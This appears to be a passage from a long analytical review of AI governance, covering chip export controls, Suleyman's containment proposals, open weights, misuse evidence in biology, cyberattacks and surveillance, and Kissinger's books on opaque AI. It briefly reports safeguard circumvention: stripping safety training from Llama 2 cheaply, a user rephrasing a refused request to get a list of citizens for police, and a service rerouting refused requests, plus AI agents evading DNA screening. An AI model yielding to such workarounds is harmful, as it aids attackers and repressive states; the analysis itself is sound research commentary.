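So the faster AI improves, the fewer months a given chip shortage delays it. That is awkward for Suleyman, who wrote that "buying time in an era of hyperevolution is invaluable". He could reply that more happens in each month of delay.

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If the United States cut off all of that computing power, the arithmetic above gives a delay of about four to six months. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reaches a similar figure, with the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Both figures are estimates and are probably too high, because chips already in China would keep working.

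### Smuggling, Chinese chips and cheaper training

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. They cost at least $4.6 billion, nearly four times the wiki's highest figure for a year of AI safety research. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

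In another case he describes, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, when all of Thailand has a few hundred. An official could have caught this by asking where the firm planned to run them.

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Epoch AI, which tracks chips and computing power, added up the allegations and reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, that would be around a million H100s.

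Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, also traced chips through Southeast Asia and found that Chinese universities were acquiring them too.

Still, the controls have clearly made a difference. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers have supplied about 20 million in total. China can compete with the United States in most other technologies, but it has perhaps a seventh of the world's AI computing power, and it gets access to a good part of that through loopholes that Washington is trying to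 close.

Chinese manufacturers cannot fill the gap yet. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that they now have more than half of China's AI chip market, but that Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. That market share is less impressive than it sounds because Nvidia can barely sell in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. If these estimates are right, controls on memory and chipmaking machines matter more in the long run than controls on finished chips, because they slow the growth of China's own chip production and the delay gets longer every year.

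Falling computing requirements for training are harder to deal with. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. After about four and a half years, a developer could train it on 760 H100s, few enough to rent without a license under the November rule. Export controls can keep a country behind the leaders for as long as the leaders keep advancing, but they can't permanently keep it from gaining any particular dangerous ability. They also do little to restrict a model whose developer has published the weights.

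How the time is used also matters. Suleyman wanted it for regulators and for defensive technologies. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to protect American technology, which it also wants the rest of the world to adopt. The rule does not slow American developers. If China falls half a year further behind while the leaders continue at full speed, regulators have no more time than before to prepare for what the leaders build. In 2023 an interviewer on 80,000 Hours reminded Suleyman that he himself had not expected a slowdown to be necessary for perhaps another ten years.

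### China's draft controls and the missing treaty

China is preparing export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will stay freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

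The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or published papers. It covers companies that deploy a restricted model abroad, but a Chinese company could still run one in China and sell its answers to customers worldwide through a website or an app. The American rule, by contrast, treats renting a chip much like shipping it. The draft could keep some Chinese know-how at home, but it would not do much to contain AI in Suleyman's sense.

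He had hoped that governments would agree to restrain themselves through "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty". As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt national security activities.

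Suleyman knew why this would be difficult. In a December 2023 essay for the IMF, he and the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote that AI supremacy is a strategic objective of every government and company with the resources to compete. The two export regimes fit that description, since each government restricts what the other can get and neither has accepted a limit on what it builds.

### Whether the steps add up

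Mitcham and Fuchs wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that there is "something deeply naive and unrealistic" about many of the proposals. They thought the steps on government and alliances were among the less crazy ones, but they doubted that the European Union or the United States could lead the world, or that any international body could detect and stop a dangerous project. They also complained that the "we" who must do all this keeps changing, from Suleyman and his co-writer to AI researchers to all of humanity. Suleyman concedes that "there is no functional 'we' here" and proposes to build one through the ninth step.

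Suleyman said in Roland Berger's *AI and society* that no element of containment "is easy or has obvious precedents". His main reply to critics is that they should not judge the steps one at a time. In his 2024 essay, he called the elements "necessary—but not sufficient" and said that they should reinforce one another. Worley accepted the steps as a starting point in an otherwise fairly harsh Air University review.

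This reply treats the steps both as layers of protection and as individually necessary, but these ideas have opposite implications. Layers can each be weak and still work well together. Four that each independently stop half of all disasters would let through only one in sixteen. But if every step is necessary, each additional one makes success less likely. Ten necessary steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, would all succeed only about 11 percent of the time. Suleyman needs the steps to be layers, so he should probably have dropped the word "necessary".

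Even as layers, the steps protect much less if they all fail for the same reason, and rivalry between states and between companies weakens several of them at once. It discourages governments from signing a treaty, gives companies a reason to keep auditors out, and turns chip controls into something to bargain with. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes Washington as choosing between deals with China and strict enforcement, and predicts that it will end up somewhere in between. Safety research is affected least, since a company can pay for it without waiting for its competitors, but on the only figures available it is still far smaller than the program Suleyman asked for.

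## Proliferation, surveillance and the survival of the state

Suleyman's ten steps leave most of the work to governments, but in the third part of *The Coming Wave*, "States of Failure", he argues that AI and synthetic biology will weaken governments before they can finish it.

Suleyman begins with what he calls the grand bargain. Citizens let the state hold more power than anyone else, including the power to use force, and in return it keeps the peace and lets them prosper. He says the bargain also depends on checks and balances that stop the state from abusing its power. The state has to be strong enough to stop a warlord but still bound by its own courts. In a 2023 interview, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he called such a state a "shackled Leviathan", a phrase the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had already used.

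Governments have found it easier to protect their citizens because large-scale violence was expensive. Suleyman and Bhaskar point out in a summary of the book that only governments and a small rich elite could build an aircraft carrier or a nuclear power plant, whereas "billionaires and street hustlers" alike will have the new tools. If a dozen people in a rented flat could shut down a country's hospitals, its citizens would still pay taxes and obey the police, but they would no longer get the protection they pay for, and some would look for it elsewhere.

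Suleyman calls anything that adds to this strain a "fragility amplifier", and some of his examples involve no attacker. In 2007 a leaking pipe at the Pirbright Institute, a British animal disease laboratory, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease that cost £147 million. Automation is another amplifier. The United States taxes labor at an average of 25 percent, he writes, but equipment and software at only 5 percent. So when a company replaces an employee with software, the government loses revenue just when it may need to help that employee.

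Suleyman expects states to drift in one of two directions. Some will become what he calls "zombie" governments, which keep the trappings of democracy but can barely provide basic services. Others will use the new tools to become dictatorships more powerful than any in history. He also imagines smaller groups running their own affairs, as Hezbollah runs schools and hospitals in parts of Lebanon. This is the most speculative part of the book, and he admits that states will get the new tools too. He told Axios that AI would "turbocharge surveillance" for autocrats while also giving their enemies more places to attack.

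### Catastrophe, dystopia and the narrow path

A weakened government faces the book's central dilemma, between catastrophe and the surveillance meant to prevent it. Suleyman expects governments to slide into surveillance gradually. A small disaster brings calls for more control, politicians weaken a few checks on power to provide it, and fewer remain when the next disaster comes. After a very large disaster, he writes, "for some dystopia may feel like a relief". He says China has around half of the world's billion surveillance cameras, and countries such as Ecuador and Ethiopia already import the technology.

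A country on Suleyman's "narrow path" between the two outcomes keeps the most dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, without giving itself the power to monitor and control everybody. Suleyman thinks countries will have to maintain this balance forever. Most democracies already do something similar with medicines. Pharmacists sell mild painkillers to anyone and keep records of the opioids they dispense, but the government doesn't watch what people take at home.

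The best example among his own proposals is screening all DNA synthesis. A company that makes DNA to order would check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens before filling it. That means watching a fairly small number of suppliers instead of the whole population, and he thinks it would not "unduly curb civil liberties". But screening may not work for long without improvement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, reports that AI agents have done better than the median human expert on tests that include evading such screening.

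The path is harder to find than the metaphor suggests, because a country can become more open and more controlled at the same time. Its criminals can have cheap hacking tools while its police have cheap surveillance. Suleyman recognizes this, observing that on the internet everyone can build a website, "but there's only one Google". Gardels, in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, sensibly concludes that both the centralized giants and the scattered groups need checks and balances.

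The book also relies on nation-states to solve the problem while describing them as falling apart. Suleyman has seen how badly states cooperate even in calmer times. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, he helped bring together hundreds of campaign groups and experts to form a common position to present to 192 governments, but the groups and experts could not agree on anything.

### How the risk grows with the number of actors

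A simple formula shows why Suleyman worries about a capability spreading, though he gives no formula himself and the numbers here are invented for illustration. If each of n actors independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, the yearly risk is about 0.001 percent with ten actors, 0.1 percent with a thousand and 63 percent with a million, even though the risk from each actor stays the same.

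The result for a million actors depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | 10 actors | 1,000 actors | 1,000,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a one-in-a-million chance, independently | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Each has a one-in-a-billion chance, independently | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| One in a million, but defenses stop 99% of attacks | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 1% |
| One in a million on average, but one obstacle may stop everyone | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

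The last row drops the assumption that the attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that some step is too hard for any of these people, and that if it isn't, each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the risk from a million people falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. This is less comforting than it looks, because if no step is too hard, about a hundred of them succeed in the same year.

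Nobody knows the value of p. It combines the chance that a person wants to kill on a huge scale, the chance that they try and the chance that they succeed. Most people who gain access to a new tool have no such wish, so p should fall as access widens, and multiplying the current rate by a larger number of users would exaggerate the risk. But defenses have to improve very quickly to keep up with a growing number of attackers. Defenses would have to stop 99.9 percent of attacks to hold the yearly risk from a million actors at 0.1 percent.

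### The dispute over open weights

Releasing a model's weights is the quickest way to spread its capabilities from a few actors to many. In September 2023, on 80,000 Hours, Suleyman argued that if companies kept releasing every new generation of the most advanced models, individuals and small groups would gain "state-like powers". He said AI would spread the power to act in the same way that social media had given anyone a newspaper's reach without its accountability.

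He was worried about models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of the day. He thought it was good that Meta had released Llama 2, then a leading open model, and saw no material increase in catastrophic risk from it. But he also expected companies to train models 1,000 times larger within three years, so by his own forecast the models he feared should be arriving about now.

He was too optimistic when he said it would be "pretty hard" to undo the safety training in an open model. That autumn, researchers reported doing it to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. His other suggestion, to remove dangerous material before a model learns from it, is more promising, because a user then has to teach the model something new instead of just stopping it from refusing.

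The case for openness is good, and Suleyman conceded some of it. Open models are cheap, anyone can experiment with them, and he called such access "the engine of progress in the past". He also admitted that his position was "a bit of a total conflict of interest", since his company had raised a great deal of money to build closed models.

Openness also helps defenders. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to look for flaws in its software, without sending patients' records to an American company. Researchers can examine an open model without asking permission, whereas METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's consent to test its monitoring. And if only three or four companies control the best AI, they and their governments have the concentrated power that Suleyman fears.

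Open models help defenders more when defenders can act quickly. A programmer who uses one to find a software flaw can often fix it the same day. Defending against a new virus takes vaccines, factories and months of work, and an attacker with the same model doesn't have to wait for any of them. Openness is therefore easier to justify for cybersecurity than for biology, but a general-purpose model has capabilities in both.

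As of December 2026, the best open-weights models are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed ones. They are far more capable than anything available when Suleyman gave that interview, and very probably more capable than the models researchers tested in mid-2025. Like chip controls, keeping a leading model's weights private therefore only delays the spread of its capabilities, in this case by some months, until people can download something comparable.

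### Whether AI helps novices with biology

Evidence from computer-based tasks supports Suleyman. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biosecurity-related questions to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use leading AI models, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help.

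But answering questions about biology is much easier than doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

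The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task that starts with a planning step done entirely on a computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting that step right, but only 29 of them later worked from a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the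 original count. The models had often given bad advice, but models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes.

This weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that only a lack of laboratory skill held the novices back. It doesn't prove that today's models would help them succeed, because Rodriguez and colleagues did not put new participants in a laboratory, and they accept that people with a bad plan might have failed later anyway. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Their argument is expert judgment, not experimental evidence, but it is a good reason to repeat the trial with current models soon.

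The total risk probably depends more on how many people try than on how much AI helps each of them. In the illustration above, making each of a thousand actors 1.4 times as likely to succeed raises the total risk from 0.1 to 0.14 percent. Increasing the number of actors to a million instead raises it to 63 percent. No trial can measure how many people would try, because nobody can ethically recruit volunteers who want to kill.

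Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude, the company's AI model, for biological research that could support weapons development. All of them were working scientists, some with state funding, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. So far the known cases fit poorly with the picture of a lone amateur. The company also writes that in 2025 it could rule out its models giving meaningful help to sophisticated users, but that it can no longer do so for its newest models. It has restricted those models' answers on biology.

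Banning accounts has limited effect. In one of the five cases, the operator of a platform that sold covert access to Claude returned within days of losing its accounts. The operator had also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

### Cyberattacks by states and by individuals

The evidence of spread is stronger for cyberattacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used Claude to do much of the work of attacking about thirty organizations. A few of the attacks succeeded. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so at that point AI was mainly helping people who were already powerful.

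By the following summer, lone operators were working in much the same way. Anthropic reports that a politically motivated hacker and several profit-seeking criminals each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A suspected member of a criminal group used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These are the most striking cases the company found, and it says they are not typical.

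A larger sample shows a similar trend. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the risk it posed with AI's help. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation.

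This is what one would expect if AI were making up for missing expertise, but the evidence is not experimental. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, had Claude grade the attackers' skill, and had no comparable group of attackers working without AI. They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. Still, the trend is consistent with the individual cases, in which, unlike in biology, the damage has already happened.

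### Spread and concentration together

States are gaining at least as much. Anthropic reports that a single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system that could intercept communications on every mobile network in the country. In China, an intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now one office that uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit used Claude to go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and picked 39 opposition accounts to watch.

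The need for a large staff has always limited secret police. Someone had to read the letters and write the reports, and some of those people leaked, refused or did the job badly. Claude also refused some requests, but in one Chinese case the user rephrased a refused request and got guidance naming ten private citizens for the police to "control".

The evidence supports both of Suleyman's fears, but not his account of how they are connected. He expects surveillance to grow mainly in response to catastrophe, as frightened citizens give up freedom for safety. These governments used AI without waiting for a catastrophe. It made it cheaper to watch dissidents, clergy and exiles, the same sort of people they watched before. There is also little sign yet that the spread of power is causing states to lose control. The criminals have cost companies money and exposed private data, but they have not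 come close to breaking the grand bargain.

In the same 2023 interview, Suleyman called proliferation the "primary threat" to the nation-state and authoritarian use of centralized power "equally bad". He may well be right to put proliferation first in biology, since one successful attack could kill millions and today's models are better than those in the trial. But concentrated power is the more immediate danger for people living under an authoritarian government.

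Anthropic could find and ban these users because it keeps Claude's weights private and can examine how people use the model. Nobody could have done that with a model running on a police department's own computers. But this protection depends on a private company monitoring its customers and deciding which of them to report.

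## Genesis and The Age of AI on knowledge humans cannot check

Suleyman worries mainly about who will get hold of AI's powers, while Kissinger and his co-authors worry more that people will come to rely on answers they cannot understand and may get used to obeying without being told why.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) recalls that he was about to skip a conference session on AI when the speaker began describing a program that would soon challenge the world's best Go players. He stayed, and came to see AI as "a potentially dominating technology in search of a guiding philosophy". He wrote another essay with Schmidt and Huttenlocher in 2019, and the three published *The Age of AI* in 2021. In the book, they predicted "the alteration of human identity and the human experience of reality". The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) took the book as a warning that AI will challenge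 the primacy of human reason.

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT appeared, the same three men published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". *Genesis* later developed this concern into a fear of "a return to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted by Publishers Weekly.

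### The steps of the argument

None of these works lays the argument out formally, but together they contain six steps:

1. Since the Enlightenment, people have trusted science because others could test each step and teach it.
2. AI systems that learn from data give answers without steps of that kind.
3. In more and more fields, their answers are better than people's.
4. Anyone who refuses the answers falls behind rivals who accept them.
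5. So people will rely on answers they cannot examine, and will lose the habit of asking for reasons.
6. Without that habit, a society may accept rulers or machines that never explain themselves.

In a passage from their 2019 essay, quoted in *The Synthesizers in Charge* (2019), Kissinger and his colleagues write that medieval people explained the universe by divine will, and that Enlightenment philosophers replaced this with reason and experiment. They think AI could produce something that is neither faith nor reason, and they cite whole populations' submission to the ideologies of the twentieth century as a modern precedent.

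Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* retells Schmidt's story that Kissinger asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to let him try its latest models. Amodei told him to come up with a question, and Kissinger asked for the design of a new religion that would spread rapidly today. According to Schmidt, the detailed plan that came back made him fully grasp the power of AI.

The argument's weakest step is its claim about the Enlightenment. Scientists can test each other's work, but most people have always taken it on trust, and scientists themselves often use things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they had good reason to, since they could see that it worked.

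### Opacity, superiority and authority

Kissinger and his co-authors conflate three properties of AI systems that often occur separately. A system is opaque if nobody can follow how it reaches its answers. It is superior if its answers are better than people's. It has authority if people act on its answers and cannot contest them.

An opaque system doesn't necessarily have authority. People can't see how a spam filter decides, but they overrule it whenever a friend's email lands in the junk folder. A system can also be better than people at a task without being opaque, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic, since an engineer can explain every step it takes. Some systems have authority although they are neither opaque nor superior. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post office branches, using figures from an accounting program called Horizon. Horizon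 was ordinary software with serious faults, but its figures carried authority because the Post Office insisted on them and the courts presumed that computers worked properly.

The main chess example in *The Age of AI* is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In 2017 it beat the leading chess program, sometimes by giving up pieces that most players would protect, even its queen. Nobody had taught it to do this, but people could see from its wins that it played well. Players have since learned from it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) extracted some of AlphaZero's ideas and turned them into chess puzzles for four grandmasters, who all got better at solving puzzles of that kind.

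The book's scientific example is halicin, an antibiotic that Suleyman also uses as an example. Researchers trained a model on more than 2,000 molecules whose effect on bacteria they had measured, and it then picked out a compound that looked unlike known antibiotics. Kissinger and his colleagues stress that the model had found patterns people could not describe. The model's reasons for choosing halicin remained unclear, but the researchers tested the drug on bacteria and in infected mice. Their 2020 paper in *Cell* also reported evidence that halicin kills bacteria by disrupting the electrochemical gradient they use for energy.

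In the 2023 essay, the authors describe asking ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. It listed six plausible articles, but one had a real title with the wrong date and the other five did not exist. The essay presents this as a sign of how hard it is to tell truth from fabrication. But the authors caught the errors without knowing what went on inside the model, because Kissinger knew what he had written. A student who asked the same question would have needed a library catalogue to catch them.

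The essay is weakest on physics. It argues that if observation creates reality in quantum theory, machines that observe at superhuman speed may speed up the evolution of reality. But a simple detector can make a quantum measurement, and laboratories had used such detectors for decades without seeing this effect.

Some early critics attacked the claim of superiority instead. Gizmodo mocked the essay because ChatGPT "can't do elementary level arithmetic", and The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* complained that *The Age of AI* largely repeated AI promoters' claims as fact. That criticism has not lasted. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, enough for a gold medal.

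### A proof too long to read

*Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) presents a proof too long for anyone to read, which makes it a strong candidate for knowledge that has to be taken on trust. The proof concerns sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The question was whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no such set is all one color. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. A computer worked through the cases, and the resulting proof filled almost 200 terabytes. A mathematician reading a thousand characters a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than a million years to finish it.

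Mathematicians can check an AI system's proof without reading it, provided it is written in Lean, a language made for such checking. A fairly small program, the kernel, accepts each line only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, no matter who or what wrote it.

Mathematicians still have to trust the kernel and the hardware it runs on, though not the AI system that wrote the proof. They also have to confirm that the statement being proved is the theorem they wanted, since a computer can certify a correct proof of the wrong statement. But experts can read the kernel, other people can write a second one, and the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof.

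Very long proofs count against the idea that people must accept unexplained knowledge on authority, but they support the idea that people can know something is true without understanding why. Mathematicians know that the coloring fails at 7,825, but they have no explanation for why it fails there that is short enough to grasp.

Even in mathematics, much AI work does not take this form. The models that reached gold-medal standard in 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people had to grade them.

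Outside mathematics, people usually have to judge a system by its record, which takes many cases. Suppose an AI system makes the right diagnosis 90 percent of the time and doctors do so 80 percent of the time. A hospital would need about 200 patients for each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. A large hospital might see that many in a month, but a foreign minister who faces one serious crisis a year would need two centuries. The minister would also never learn how a crisis would have ended if the government had ignored the system.

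Kissinger's argument is therefore strongest in his own field and weakest for his co-authors' favorite examples, which come from games and laboratory science. The more serious danger is that an AI system builds an excellent record on questions people can check, and its users then defer to it on questions they can't.

The politics chapter of *Genesis* comes closer to this danger. According to SoBrief's summary, *Genesis* revives Plato's idea of rule by a uniquely wise king and sets it against the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered through a society. AI might weaken Hayek's objection by gathering far more of that knowledge than any ministry could, but this would not give the planner a right to rule. A town may want to keep an inefficient hospital because people were born there, and better forecasts don't make that preference a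 mistake. The Kirkus Reviews critic wrote that "autocrats may perk up" at the idea of a machine that always chooses correctly.

### Changing people or changing machines

If AI keeps pulling ahead, people could try to keep up by changing themselves. In their chapter on strategy, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt reduce the choice to one question, whether people will grow to resemble the machines or the machines will grow to resemble people.

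Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie (2024), in *AI Can Save Humanity*, use the term *Homo technicus* for a humanity that lives in symbiosis with machines. The term, which already appears in the 2023 essay, describes an age that could bring profound intellectual advances if AI does not kill us first. It doesn't require an implant, so a doctor who makes every diagnosis with an AI system would probably qualify.

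In *Genesis*, coevolution can include altering the human body. The book discusses links between brains and computers, and even a hereditary line of people designed to work with AI, but calls such redesign generally undesirable. It warns that redesign could split humanity into lines of very unequal power and make people depend physically as well as mentally on a "foreign" intelligence. The Washington Times (2024) reported the book's warning that people might need to consider engineering themselves biologically, which makes *Genesis* sound more favorable to the idea than it is.

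A simpler objection is that genetic change would be too slow. A child whose parents chose such genes in the year *Genesis* came out would turn eighteen in 2042. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* makes a similar point about brain implants, arguing that the cautiously optimistic authors either overrate the implants or underrate the speed of AI.

So in Genesis, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt prefer what they call coexistence, in which people stay recognizably human and make the machines more like themselves. But in the chapter on security, they hope people will accept AI as a mediator because it lacks human self-interest. This is inconsistent, since it values AI for being unlike us. They would presumably answer that AI should copy only our better qualities, but someone would still have to decide which qualities those are.

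### Why dignity is the test

Their answer begins with human dignity. If machines are going to be more intelligent than people, intelligence can't be the measure of a person's worth, so they need a standard that doesn't depend on it. Kissinger took his from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as a means. Losey and Schmidt both trace Kissinger's concern with dignity partly to April 1945, when, as a 21-year-old American soldier whose Jewish family had fled Germany, he helped liberate the concentration camp at Ahlem.

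*Genesis* provisionally defines dignity, in SoBrief's summary, as belonging to beings who are vulnerable and mortal and who are free to choose good over evil. It concludes that AI probably lacks dignity, since AI systems are not born, do not die and feel no fear, and suggests treating them "like literary characters". Bayesian Investor calls this a confused mix that shows limited understanding of where AI is headed.

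Genesis also uses Kant oddly. He based dignity on the capacity to reason about what is right and act on it, and he meant this to cover any rational being, human or not. A machine might meet that standard one day. Genesis adds birth, death and fear, and these additions exclude the machine. The freedom condition would also exclude some humans, because a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia can't choose between good and evil in the required sense. The authors admit that their definition may not fit every human circumstance, and they leave open a separate category of dignity for AI.

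Dignity is more useful as a test of how people are treated than of what machines are. A hospital might use an opaque system to decide who gets a liver. Even if the system saves more lives than the surgeons did, a patient it turns down can reasonably ask why, and replying only that the computer decided treats that patient as an item to sort. The hospital could give a better answer without explaining the network's inner workings. It could publish the criteria, show the system's record, and let a doctor reopen the case. These measures fit the authors' conclusion that people must keep "the power of conscious choice", and they are more definite than anything the authors say about dignity in general.

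### Whether machines can learn from doxa

*Genesis* would not rely on written rules alone to make machines more like us, because rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. It also notes that a system trained on human ratings may learn to please the raters without doing what they wanted. It therefore proposes adding what the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called doxa, which SoBrief explains as the largely unspoken norms and assumptions people absorb from everyday life. For example, no law forbids a company to send a widow an invoice during her husband's funeral, but most adults know not to. An AI system would learn these norms by observing how people behave, in addition to being given laws and agreements.

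Part of this already works. Language models learn many unwritten norms from their training text, and a current model would very probably advise against sending the invoice. But knowing a norm doesn't guarantee following it, since a swindler also has to know a good deal about trust and politeness. The authors agree that teaching an AI to understand us and then hoping for respect is not a strategy "likely to succeed".

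Bourdieu used the word critically. Doxa, for him, is what people never think to question, and it helps keep unfair arrangements in place because those who suffer from them take them to be natural. A machine trained on everyday behavior in most European countries in 1900 would have learned that women do not vote, and more examples of the same behavior would not have corrected it. Reformers changed the norm by putting it into words and arguing against it, after which it was no longer doxa in Bourdieu's sense.

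Norms also conflict. The authors accept that "no single culture should expect to dictate" the morality of machines to another, and they want different rules for each country and, ideally, for each user. But a machine often has to act among people who disagree, and averaging their views may not give an answer. Suppose a teenager tells an AI tutor about taking drugs, and three equally large communities rank what the tutor should do:

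| Community | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tell the parents | Tell a doctor | Tell nobody |
| B | Tell a doctor | Tell nobody | Tell the parents |
| C | Tell nobody | Tell the parents | Tell a doctor |

Two of the three communities prefer telling the parents over telling a doctor, two prefer telling a doctor over telling nobody, and two prefer telling nobody over telling the parents. Whatever the tutor does, a majority would rather it did something else. The tutor already knows what everyone thinks, so more observation would not help.

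Many norms also assume that the person following them has human limits. Looking up an old classmate online is acceptable, but an AI system that looks up everybody in a city every day is running a surveillance program, even though a polite person might do any one of those searches. People have no long-standing customs for an agent that can be in a million places at once, so there is little doxa about it to learn.

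Unwritten norms, or doxa, can help a machine behave tactfully where people broadly agree. *Genesis* also allows for "baseline constraints" that hold whatever the local rules are. These can't come from doxa, because their purpose is to overrule it when it is cruel, so people have to write them down and defend them in public. Dignity is the obvious candidate, and it would have helped if *Genesis* had named a few things that dignity forbids.

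### How reviewers received Genesis

That lack of detail is the most common complaint about the book. The Publishers Weekly reviewer called its advice to develop AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out". Library Journal's reviewer warned that some readers may find it "never quite moves beyond the realm of hypothesis", and found no persuasive support for the claim that AI would soon be beyond most people's comprehension. The book did not provide that support, though later events have provided some.

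Others found the book uneven. Kirkus described its insights as "astute if often oddball". The New York Journal of Books reviewer admired the warning about "information without explanation" but thought that some of the prose resembled theology and that deference to Kissinger sometimes made the questions less pointed. Bayesian Investor thought the weakest parts were about present-day AI, which often repeated claims already discredited by the time the book came out.

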